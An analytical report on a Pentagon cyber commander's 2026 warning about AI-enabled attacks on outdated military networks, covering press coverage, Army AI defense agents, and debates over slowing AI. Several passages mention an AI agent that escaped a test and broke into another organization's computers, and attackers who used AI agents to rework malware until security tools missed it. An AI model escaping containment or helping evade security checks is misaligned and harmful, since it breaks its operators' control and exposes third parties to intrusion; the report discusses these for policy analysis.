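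Ceder's description of the research as covering weaknesses in "U.S. Navy shipboard systems" goes a little further than Anthropic's text. Anthropic described only a catalog. It reported no attempt to break into a ship, and it did not say that the Navy used the affected versions of these products. Merchant ships also carry satellite terminals and industrial controls.

The flaws were also already in the public CVE catalog, so they were not zero-days. The risk from them depends largely on whether the crew has installed any patches the makers have issued. Stanton's complaint about deferred maintenance applies here, since a ship at sea may have to wait until it can safely take its communications offline.

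Information about people can also help with both kinds of attack. A list of sailors' names could help a hacker write a convincing email to one of them, though it would not guide a missile. Anthropic did not say what the Iran-linked user wanted the names for. Another Iran-linked user in its report built a tool to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora from open sources, and also used Claude to disguise malware. The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals* covered the two cases together, though Anthropic treated them as the work of separate actors.

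Hackers can also break into networks to watch a place directly. A group that Anthropic associated with Russian espionage used flaws in camera streaming services to access live video from customers' cameras. Anthropic did not report that anyone had used the video to direct an attack. But live video, unlike an old photograph, shows what is happening now, and a defender would have to fix the streaming service to cut off the hackers' access.

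The report's chapter on cyberattacks is more relevant to Stanton's warning than the naval case CBS News featured. The same Russian-linked group used AI agents to check whether security products recognized its malware, and to rebuild it until they did not. That supports Stanton's argument that static defenses will fail against attackers who use AI. But Anthropic placed less weight than he did on newly found flaws. It wrote that many commentators focus on AI developing exploits in large numbers, but that the greater risk lay in attackers working faster and more widely at every stage of an intrusion. One method it described was racing to exploit n-days, which are publicly known flaws, before owners patched their machines.

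## The Washington Post story of 17 September and the responses to it

The Washington Post published its story on Thursday 17 September, a week after Stanton spoke. Raw Story had a summary online by 6:42 a.m. Eastern time, and outlets in Israel, Turkey and Russia covered it the same day. DefenseScoop had already reported the warning on the afternoon of the speech. The Post added comments from outside experts and an explanation of where the maintenance money had gone. It also connected the speech to the wider argument about AI, which had become much more intense during the week.

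### What the Post added to the speech

According to Raw Story, Stanton said the department had underfunded its networks to pay for advanced weapons. i24NEWS gave the same explanation but attributed it to the Post. *На Западе заявили, что Пентагон годами откладывал обновление компьютерных сетей* (Мамаев, 2026), an article for the Russian state news site Vesti, also gave this explanation but did not make clear whose it was. In DefenseScoop's account of the speech, Stanton complained of deferred upkeep but did not say what the department had bought instead.

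Senators had already heard the charge in March, when Rounds told his subcommittee that money budgeted for IT was going to other priorities. He also warned that outdated systems and slow processes had become a strategic risk, according to OrissaPost's *Pentagon pushes IT overhaul to gain edge in modern warfare*.

Michael Horowitz, who runs the defense program at the Council on Foreign Relations, agreed with this diagnosis. Raw Story quoted him calling network modernization "a pretty urgent priority". He warned that adversaries could exploit the gap to steal military data and disrupt US defenses. He also said the department had long treated network security as an afterthought and diverted funds to higher-profile projects.

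Horowitz's explanation makes Stanton's promise of "No more" harder to keep. A commander can order cyber operators to stop putting off patches and upgrades, as Stanton did. But an order can't produce a patch for a product its maker no longer supports, and replacing that product costs money. If Horowitz is right about the diverted funds, ending deferred maintenance depends at least as much on the people who write the defense budget as on the people who run the networks.

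Stanton had described what attackers could do with AI tools. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology added that far more people could now do it. "You don't need to be a math genius," he said.

This changes less for the Pentagon than for a hospital or a small company. Russian and Chinese intelligence services employed elite hackers long before these tools existed, so AI mainly gives them speed and volume. The new attackers would be criminals, smaller states and individuals. They would still have to reach the military's secret networks, which are separate from the public internet. Leiserson's point therefore applies best to systems that outsiders can reach, such as public websites.

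Raw Story reported that the Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment, so the department did not explain what the tenfold figure counted or how large the maintenance backlog was. Its silence is weak evidence of anything else, because Stanton, a serving officer, had already spoken in public, and officials have good reasons not to discuss weaknesses in a military network with reporters.

Raw Story also wrote that the Pentagon was "now seeking proposals" for Project Griffin, a pilot program to build AI agents for defense. DefenseScoop attributed the project to the Army and had reported the Army's request to industry in August, before the warning.

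### The order of events

By 17 September people had been arguing about AI for nine days, since Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Sen. Bernie Sanders agreed with him the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

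The executives' endorsements quickly followed Amodei's essay. Murphy (2026) had reported Altman's and Musk's endorsements by mid-afternoon Eastern time on 12 September, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Two days later, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" in a post that RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report, quoted at length.

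| Date in September | Event | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Coxon announces his resignation | AI in general | Fortune |
| 9 | Sanders agrees with Coxon and promises a bill | AI in general | Fortune |
| 10 | Stanton gives his warning | Pentagon networks | DefenseScoop |
| 10 | Anthropic publishes its report on the misuse of Claude | Targeting, among other misuse | Ceder |
| 10 | Trump dismisses the idea that AI could cause human extinction | AI in general | Stanciuc |
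| 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk back him | AI in general | Murphy |
| 13 | Trump rejects a slowdown | AI in general | Superville and Tang |
| 14 | Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax | AI in general | RTL Today |
| 14 | Vance questions the companies' motives | AI in general | IANS |
| 16 | CBS News reports on the Iran-linked user of Claude | Targeting | CBS News |
| 17 | The Post publishes its story | Pentagon networks | Raw Story |

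### Which statements responded to the warning

Horowitz and Leiserson were the only people named in the coverage who responded directly. They spoke for a story about Stanton's speech, discussing the weakness of networks and how attackers could exploit it.

Most of the other statements were about AI in general, and all of them came before the Post's story. Coxon and Sanders spoke before Stanton did. Judging by their words, Amodei, Altman, Musk, Trump and Vance were probably not reacting to Stanton's speech, although the dates allow it, since anyone could have read about the speech from the afternoon of 10 September. Amodei cited the speed of AI progress and the Hugging Face break-in, Altman and Musk endorsed his call, and Trump and Vance were answering it. The Associated Press noted on 16 September that the executives' agreement had followed Coxon's resignation.

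The same story quoted Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the Department of Homeland Security. Reese suggested judging AI as people judge airlines, which succeed when they run on time and don't crash. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," he said. His comments were about the AI industry's standards rather than the Pentagon's computers.

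Trump's "hoax" remark is the one readers could most easily mistake for an answer to Stanton. Raw Story reported, under a headline about a general's alarm, that the president had dismissed "the alarm" as a hoax. But in his post, Trump defined the hoax as the idea "that AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World", with robots marching into cities. RTL Today reported that he compared it to warnings about climate change. Stanton had not predicted any of this, and Trump neither disputed nor accepted the case for patching old systems in his post.

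The CBS report was about a different danger, the targeting of US naval forces. The case behind it is related to Stanton's subject mainly because the Iran-linked user researched vulnerabilities in shipboard systems, as Schuler reported.

### How the news reports joined the subjects

On 10 September, DefenseScoop had already linked the speech to the wider debate. It described Stanton as "adding to the drumbeat of warnings" about hacking by AI agents, and mentioned Coxon's resignation and an incident that Anthropic had disclosed the day before. It was the fourth incident Anthropic had reported, and the company had missed it in an initial review. The connection to agents is sound, because an agent that escapes a test and breaks into another organization's computers is using the skill that Stanton feared an enemy would have.

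Raw Story covered Coxon, the three executives and Trump in one paragraph, between Stanton's words and the experts' comments. It said the executives had "since" backed a slowdown, meaning since Coxon's resignation, though readers could take it to mean since Stanton's speech. The next sentence begins with "But" and introduces the specialists who thought the Pentagon's networks were the more immediate danger, which presents the two subjects as competing for attention.

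i24NEWS merged them. After quoting Stanton, it wrote that executives and lawmakers had "expressed similar concerns regarding the technology", and then that Trump had dismissed "these concerns". A reader would conclude that Amodei was worried about the Pentagon's old computers and that Trump had brushed the general aside, and there is no evidence for either. i24NEWS named no lawmakers. Rounds would have fitted the description, but he had spoken in March.

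Anadolu Ajansı kept the events in better order, placing Stanton's remarks after Coxon's resignation and presenting the executives' calls and the response from Trump and Vance as a separate exchange. Мамаев left out Coxon, the executives and Trump, and instead reminded his Russian readers of a report about chaos at the Pentagon under Hegseth.

### Whether network weakness is the more pressing danger

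Anadolu, writing in Turkish, quoted the Post as reporting that cybersecurity experts considered the Pentagon's exposure to AI-driven attacks an urgent threat and an even more important concern than the "existential debate" gripping Washington. Raw Story called it "more immediate", while i24NEWS called it urgent and made no comparison. None of the three attributed a comparison to Horowitz or Leiserson by name, and the phrase "a pretty urgent priority" includes no comparison between network repairs and anything else.

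The threat to the Pentagon's networks is probably "more immediate" than extinction, because the old flaws are there now and attackers already have AI tools. The warnings of extinction concern the coming years, and Fortune reported that some AI developers think the technology could threaten human life by the end of the decade. But an attacker still has to get from a minor flaw to something important on a military network, and none of these reports describes a case in which AI helped someone do that to the Pentagon. Readers would have much better evidence if the department's own testers tried it with AI agents and published even a rough success rate.

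i24NEWS and Мамаев both reported that fixing the systems would take a long time. That makes the repairs more urgent, because a job that takes years has to start well before the damage is expected. But the same reasoning applies to the danger of extinction if Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is right that nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence.

"More important" is much harder to defend. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one in ten chance of a network breach contributing to a military defeat that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is 10,000. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a one in 800,000 chance of it would have the same expected toll. Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than one in ten within a decade. Even if the defeat killed 10 million people, a one in 8,000 chance of extinction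 would match its expected toll.

By this measure, the stronger claim is true only if extinction is close to impossible, as Trump believes, or if a breach could cause something comparable, such as a nuclear war. The claim depends on both how exposed the networks are and how likely AI is to kill everyone. Cybersecurity experts know a great deal about the first, but their expertise gives them no special insight into the second.

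The experts may have been making a more practical point about what defense officials should work on first. Anadolu's wording refers to a threat to the "national security apparatus", whose staff know how to fix a network. Stanton can order an office to install a patch, but he has no comparable way to make an AI model safe. An official in his position could reasonably work on patches first even if he thought extinction was the greater danger.

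Congress and the White House can act on both problems, so for them the ranking matters only if work on one takes money or attention from the other. The news reports contain little evidence that it does. Horowitz said the money had gone to higher-profile initiatives, and according to retellings of the Post's story, it had gone to advanced weapons. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it had gone to AI safety research.

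### Direct responses after 17 September

A limited search for later responses, focused on members of Congress, found none that directly addressed Stanton's warning. The search did not separately cover former officials or security researchers, some of whom may well have commented. Lawmakers may also have raised the matter in closed briefings.

The closest response from Congress was a bipartisan Senate bill on a related subject, the commercial frontier models that the Defense Department uses. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Overseeing AI suppliers would not get old servers patched, though it relates to another of Stanton's worries, which he showed when he refused to allow agents that their operators didn't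 understand.

The senators who oversee these networks may have found little in the speech to respond to. In March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, had told them that its "digital backbone" was a "weapon system", and Rounds had described the neglect as strongly as Stanton did. Members less interested in military computing may have been occupied with the argument over slowing AI.

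Most of the follow-up came from the Pentagon. Stanton returned to the subject in November with the appeal for training and standardization that Harper reported. On 3 December, *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reported that defense leaders were working to secure legacy hardware, which is often the hardest to patch.

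## What the government did from September to December 2026

Between Stanton's speech and early December, the Army hired two companies to build AI agents for network defense, and a Pentagon official announced that all cybersecurity staff would have to train in AI. Much of this work had begun before Stanton spoke, and little of it was maintenance. President Trump kept opposing general limits on the pace of AI development, although the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their research.

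### The chief information officer's plans

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had promised to deal with the backlog about a year before Stanton publicly complained about it. She said at her confirmation hearing that she would "actively address tech debt" and "surgically prioritize modernization initiatives", according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Nominee Plans to Tackle Tech Debt, Boost Cybersecurity*.

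Her statements in 2026 were more about how her office should work. Her written testimony to a House subcommittee in March, *Transforming the Department of War’s Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program* (Davies, 2026), presented better technology and security as an advantage in war. In July she said in an interview, *Seizing the digital advantage at DOD* (Graham, 2026), that her office was changing from a backend policy shop into a strategic unit. On the day of Stanton's speech, *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says* (Graham, 2026) quoted her as wanting to use the department's skilled people "in a much more effective way".

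None of these statements set a date for replacing old systems. The firmest published deadline is still 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027, for reaching the target level of zero trust.

In November the White House also made Davies acting national cyber director, the official who advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates digital policy across the government. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Davies was replacing Sean Cairncross. Davies wrote on X that the country could dominate in cyberspace, but "only if we modernize".

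Her appointment gives the president an adviser who knows the Pentagon's backlog well, which may help the department get money for repairs. The appointment could also leave her less time for the Pentagon, though Matishak did not say whether she would keep her old post. The Senate, which Democrats will control from January, must confirm a permanent director.

### Project Griffin

Project Griffin is an Army pilot program to build AI agents that can respond to attacks faster than human analysts. The Army asked companies for proposals in August, about three weeks before Stanton's warning. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) described the system the Army wanted, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON.

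IRON's agents would read data from the Army's network sensors, judge whether an event was an attack, and respond through security tools such as the Microsoft Defender antivirus program. Responses would include adjusting firewalls and patching vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). The system would have to automatically log everything it did. Administrators could set "confidence thresholds" that determine the level of response, stop pending actions within seconds with a "master kill switch", and reverse commands with an "undo" function.

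The thresholds matter because attacks are rare among the events that sensors record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sensors flag a million events a day and 100 of them are attacks. An agent that judges 99 percent of events correctly would catch 99 of the attacks, but it would also respond to about 10,000 harmless events. If it responded by cutting computers off from the network, it would cut off about 100 legitimate users for every attacker. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the ratio would be about one to one, which might still be too high for a headquarters in the middle of a battle.

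The manual controls partly meet Stanton's condition that operators know what an agent is doing. But a switch that stops pending actions doesn't undo completed ones, and an agent may complete many actions in a few seconds. Reversing a firewall change can restore a radio link, but the unit will already have been without it for some time.

Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, raised two other problems at a conference in August. An attacker who hijacked an agent that could change firewalls would be able to change them too. "We need help in implementing agents securely," Sok told the companies. He also asked them to keep down the cost of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to bill for their models. Agents that read sensor data all day use many tokens, so a system that is cheap as a pilot could be expensive across the whole Army.

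Companies had until 27 August to submit short proposals. The Army received more than 100, narrowed them to ten and then chose two. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reported in late October that the winners were Amazon Web Services (AWS) and World Wide Technology, a technology services company. World Wide Technology said it was working with another company, Crogl, to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use. Harper gave no delivery date.

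The pilot is worth $2.6 million in total. For fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon requested about $64 billion for IT and cyber activities, nearly 25,000 times as much. $2.6 million is a sensible amount to spend on finding out whether agents can do this work safely, but it won't have much effect on the network as a whole.

Griffin grew out of a wider Army program that had already held exercises with industry. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* described an April exercise in which more than a dozen companies worked through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific region and advised the Army on where to invest in automated defenses. AWS took part and later won one of the two Griffin awards. The Army needed advice from companies that understand AI agents, but those companies also sell agents and had little reason to recommend replacing old servers instead.

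### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's part of the network, set up Task Force Lexington in April to build its own AI agents. The task force began with nearly a dozen civilians and service members under a colonel. Its first agents did narrow jobs, such as data engineering. By October it had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). These teams are the military's specialists in finding intruders and securing important systems.

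Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said the agents first train and operate in a sandbox, an isolated test environment where mistakes do no harm. Human operators check their work and retrain them, and the command has let them into the Army's live network "over time". It gives them few permissions at first and more as they improve.

Eubank said none of the agents had "strayed" so far. That is encouraging, but he didn't say how many agents were working, how many tasks they had done or how often people had corrected them. Some incidents may also have gone undetected, just as Anthropic missed one of its own in an initial review. The command's step-by-step approach should at least limit the damage if an agent misbehaves.

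The task force has begun sharing its tools with other military organizations, including Stanton's Cyber Defense Command. If Stanton adopts them, agents tested on the Army's part of the network could operate on parts that other organizations own. Those parts may have different equipment and settings, so the agents may not succeed there. This is another reason for the standardization Stanton wants.

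In April, Eubank had told reporters that AI should do more than assist people. According to Axios, he said "we're going to be more behind than we believe" if AI is limited to "augmenting the human". His command planned to test new AI tools in cycles of 30 to 90 days before buying them through the normal process. At that pace, it could try several generations of a tool in the time the department often takes to approve one.

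### AI training and the shortage of staff

On 17 November, Mark Gorak, who oversees the cyber workforce from the chief information officer's office, said that AI would become a "fundamental requirement" in training for every cybersecurity role. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) described this as mandatory. Gorak announced it on stage at a conference, and the article gives no deadline, number of hours or list of skills, so it is hard to judge how much will change.

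The department defines 79 cybersecurity roles, three more than the year before. Gorak said it was also short 24,000 people, out of a workforce of about 240,000. The shortage could itself delay maintenance, because an office with too few administrators tends to fix breakdowns before doing upgrades. DefenseScoop reported that in October the department had put off cuts to cyber pay with a one-year transition plan, which may have kept the shortage from growing.

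Gorak wants to hire people for what they can do. He would put applicants in a cyber range, a simulated practice network, and have them do the job's tasks under a strict time limit. They could use AI, and he suggested they would not finish in 30 minutes without it.

Stanton had asked for a different kind of training, in programming, network protocols and the equipment. Someone trained to work with an AI model may install patches faster, but still needs those fundamentals to notice when the model proposes a harmful change. The two kinds of training could work well together if the department pays for both.

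### Maintenance and the money for it

Only some of the government's steps deal with old systems directly. Bernstein reported on 3 December that defense leaders were trying to secure legacy hardware, with a focus on weapon systems and operational technology. This step comes closest to what Stanton asked for. But securing an old machine can mean isolating it or monitoring it more closely, which leaves it in service and still in need of replacement.

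Operational technology includes ordinary equipment such as freezers, which few commanders would have listed among their important systems. Nextgov reported in October that officials suspected Iran of a series of cyberattacks on freezers at military bases. The Pentagon was investigating. If the suspicion is right, attackers found a way to spoil soldiers' food.

The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which began operating in October, deals with one cause of old software, the slow approval of new software. DefenseScoop described the project that month as an effort to make it easier for vendors to bring software onto Army systems. Faster approval could let an office replace an unsupported program sooner, if it has the money to buy a replacement.

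| Step | When it began or became public | Published money or deadline | Effect on deferred maintenance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies's promise to reduce technical debt | 2025 | None | Direct, if carried out | GovCIO Media |
| Task Force Lexington | April 2026 | None | Little, since its agents mainly operate and defend networks | Lawrence |
| Project Griffin | August 2026 | $2.6 million | Some, since its agents may install patches | Harper; SC Media |
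| Project Gatekeeper | October 2026 | None | Indirect, through faster software approval | DefenseScoop |
| AI training for cyber staff | November 2026 | None | Indirect, through faster work | Vincent |
| Securing legacy hardware | Reported December 2026 | None | Direct | Bernstein |

The most important gap is the lack of a published sum for repairs. Congress's annual defense authorization bill sets policy and can order the department to retire old systems, but the money has to come from a separate appropriations bill. None of the reports on these programs links them to an amount in either bill for fiscal year 2027.

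That fiscal year began on 1 October, and the department was still working under a continuing resolution in November, when DefenseScoop reported an official's argument that the resolution was not slowing a missile defense program. A continuing resolution is a temporary law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level of spending and usually prevents them from starting new programs. An office can keep patching under one, but it may have to wait to start replacing a network. Stanton had promised in September to end the practice of putting off upgrades, but the department already had a new reason to delay some of them because of the budget process.

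### The November outages

A series of technical failures in mid-November showed what can go wrong when organizations patch. Disruptions occurred every weekday from Thursday 12 November to the following Tuesday. *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026) listed a nationwide halt to air travel, a failure of Microsoft's email services and a temporary disruption to the NSA's network. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and Matishak described the affected system as the agency's classified communications network. Neither article mentions damage to the wider network that Stanton's command defends.

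Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that, based on what officials knew at the time, the disruptions were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* that officials traced the failures to routine maintenance and patching.

The administration was under criticism and had reason to reassure people, but Sen. Mark Warner, a Democrat, also saw no sign of a coordinated attack. He suggested that fixing vulnerabilities found with AI could be straining computer networks, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026).

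If Warner is right, AI can disrupt networks without anyone attacking them, by finding flaws faster than people can test the fixes. Stanton described this problem with his example of an infantryman's radio. That risk doesn't justify delaying patches, since an old flaw stays dangerous until it is fixed. But it suggests that a department with a 30-year backlog should expect some outages as it catches up, and should prepare spare systems before it patches the most important ones.

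### AI in the Trump–Xi talks

Trump received Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, a week after the Post's story. The meeting launched a US–China dialogue on AI, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries.

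The United States and China did not agree to slow down AI development. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the summit ended without a binding agreement on AI, and that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer saw "no specific new AI developments". According to Mills, the governments had agreed only to discuss the incident channel, while the Associated Press story on ABC News implied a firmer commitment. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Eleven days earlier, he had said that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president.

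An incident channel could still help the people who defend military networks. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and broke into a Pentagon supply system, American officials would see an intrusion from China and might take it for preparation for war. A quick message from Beijing could calm them, if they believed it. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so the channel would work better if each side also shared evidence, such as the records of the test.

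The White House said Trump and Xi had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration had adopted this name for AI in general, and Army officials now speak of "SI-enabled" cyber defenses. The name can be confused with "superintelligence" as researchers use the word, but the Army was not proposing to put that kind of system on its network.

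The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

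That commitment limits how armed forces use AI, but not how fast companies improve it. Its effect depends on what counts as a military decision. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, had said in August that Griffin's agents might one day respond to attacks without a human operator. Such a system would break the agreement if blocking an intruder is a military decision, but if only the use of weapons counts, the agreement hardly affects cyber defense. Bessent did not make clear which definition applies.

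### Bills on the pace and testing of AI

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill uses "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense. The article argues that the ban would cover systems people already use. How much it would cover depends heavily on how the bill defines the precursor traits.

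The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. In November Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders continued to ask for the broader measure. According to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Newsweek, 2026), he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December. Democratic control of the Senate may help either proposal get a hearing, but Trump could veto either one, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

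On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, organizations that evaluate models would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

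This requires more of the government than Amodei's June proposal, under which officials could block a model if outside tests found unacceptable risks. A test can show that a model is able to break into well-defended networks, but it can't easily show that somebody is about to use the model for that, and a judge might reasonably read "imminent" as requiring such proof. Involving a court does protect companies from politically motivated bans, which Amodei had worried about in June. A bill could give that protection and still let the government act on test results, for example by letting a company appeal after officials block its model.

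The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### How to measure the pace

A law or agreement to slow AI needs a way to measure progress. Governments have often measured it by the amount of computation used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Amodei's June proposal also relied on a computing threshold.

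Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, questioned this measure on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, so Biden's threshold would not have covered them.

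A fixed limit on computation would slow progress for a while and then allow most of it to resume, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that they become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and with about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Regulators could lower the limit every year, but they would have to predict how much algorithms were going to improve.

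Kaplan's alternative is to measure the capabilities of the models themselves. Those are what people fear, but testing them is harder than counting chips, and a finished model can't be tested until the developer has built it. Limits on computing power would still have some effect, because researchers need computers to discover better algorithms. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His post came from a company, and no US agency had adopted a measure of pace by early December.

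### The request to pause cryptography research

In the government's most direct attempt to slow any AI work that autumn, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics of codes that protect data. The New York Times reported the request in early December, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency also wanted the companies to restrict further work to a small team that would coordinate with it.

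The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. They responded publicly on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), but did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

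Military networks use codes to protect messages sent over cables, satellite links and radio. Someone who could break a code might read those messages without entering any Pentagon computer, so even fully patching the computers would not keep the messages secret. The remedy is to replace the code everywhere it is used, which is slow when it is built into the hardware of a radio or satellite. This would be especially difficult for a department that has deferred maintenance for decades.

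The NSA approves the codes that protect American secrets and also breaks foreign codes. It might want a pause to give defenders time to replace a weak code, or to keep secret a weakness it could exploit. The public accounts do not show which reason mattered more.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the leading cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing the research. Goldwasser favored careful disclosure, but wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Trump had made a similar argument against a general slowdown, and the NSA's request is open to the same objection. If Chinese researchers can also find the weakness, an American pause won't help unless somebody uses the time to replace the code.

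The request has some advantages over a general slowdown. It concerns only one subject and two companies, so the United States would lose little of its lead in AI. The agency also knows which codes it needs to protect and can judge when it has replaced them, whereas there is no agreed test for when a model is safe enough for work to continue.

### Whether the administration accepts narrower limits

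Trump's government had accepted narrow limits on security grounds before. It had briefly banned two Anthropic models in June, although its executive order that month kept reviews of new models voluntary. The NSA's request went further than the ban in one respect, because it covered the companies' internal research as well as the release of finished models.

These cases suggest that the administration will restrict AI when officials can name a specific danger and keep control of the decision. Trump's refusal to support general rules at home or abroad is consistent with that. But the evidence is weak, because a request from one agency isn't a presidential policy, the companies did not announce that they would comply, and neither measure was meant to slow the development of more capable models.

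Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement would be a harder test. It targets a specific danger, as the NSA named one, but AI developers already use their models to help build new ones. Stopping that work would slow every leading American AI company at once, which Trump rejected in September.

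## Whether slower AI development would make military networks safer

In September, news reports covered Stanton's warning alongside the calls for a slowdown, but nobody they quoted said that slower AI development would protect the Pentagon's networks. Stanton wanted upgrades and training, Amodei wanted time to work on alignment, and Trump wanted to stay ahead of China. Since AI has made old networks more dangerous, slower development could plausibly make them safer, depending mostly on how fast the department can repair its systems and how much attackers can do with the models they already have.

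### The case for a slowdown and the case against it

The case for slowing down is that new models find and combine flaws faster than engineers can repair old systems. If attackers start using each new model soon after it appears, a delay gives engineers time to fix flaws before the next model exposes them. The delay helps only if they use it for repairs, and a server whose upgrade the department postpones again would be no safer after an extra year.

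Opponents of a slowdown can accept that new models are dangerous and still doubt that slowing down would help. Existing models would stay in use, and nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded. Developers in rival countries may keep building new models. Defenders would also have to do without the next model, which might have helped them find flaws, write patches and test them for side effects.

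### A backlog with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people find 100 flaws a month in the software on a military network and that the network's engineers fix 100 a month. The backlog of known, unfixed flaws is stable. Then better AI models appear, and people find 1,000 flaws a month while the engineers still fix 100. The backlog now grows by 900 a month. (The tenfold jump echoes Stanton's figure for zero-days, but only because it makes the arithmetic easy.)

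If every AI developer stopped improving its models at that moment, people would still find 1,000 flaws a month with the models they had. The backlog would still grow by 900 flaws a month, or 10,800 in a year. A freeze has some value because it keeps that growth from speeding up, but only more repair capacity or fewer flaws left to find can end it.

The supply of flaws eventually runs out. If the software contained 50,000 undiscovered flaws and nobody added new ones, people would find the last of them after 50 months. By then 45,000 would still need repair, which would take the engineers another 37 and a half years at 100 a month.

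A freeze is much more useful if someone also pays for repair capacity to keep growing. Suppose the engineers fix 75 more flaws each month than the month before. If discoveries are frozen at 1,000 a month, repairs catch up with them after a year. By then the backlog has grown by 5,850, but it shrinks from that point until it is gone. If discoveries also rise by 75 a month, repairs never catch up, and the backlog keeps growing by 900 a month.

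The example so far assumes that everyone stops. If American developers stop and a rival's do not, the rival's model might eventually find the same 1,000 flaws a month and another 1,000 that American models miss. Those extra flaws would be zero-days known only to the rival, so the department could not add them to its repair list. With a US lead of roughly six months, this could begin about six months into the freeze.

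This objection is weaker when engineers can't repair flaws as fast as they find them. Engineers who can fix only 100 flaws a month gain little from learning about another 1,000, except that they can choose the worst ones from a longer list. A department that repaired every flaw it found would lose much more by falling behind in finding them.

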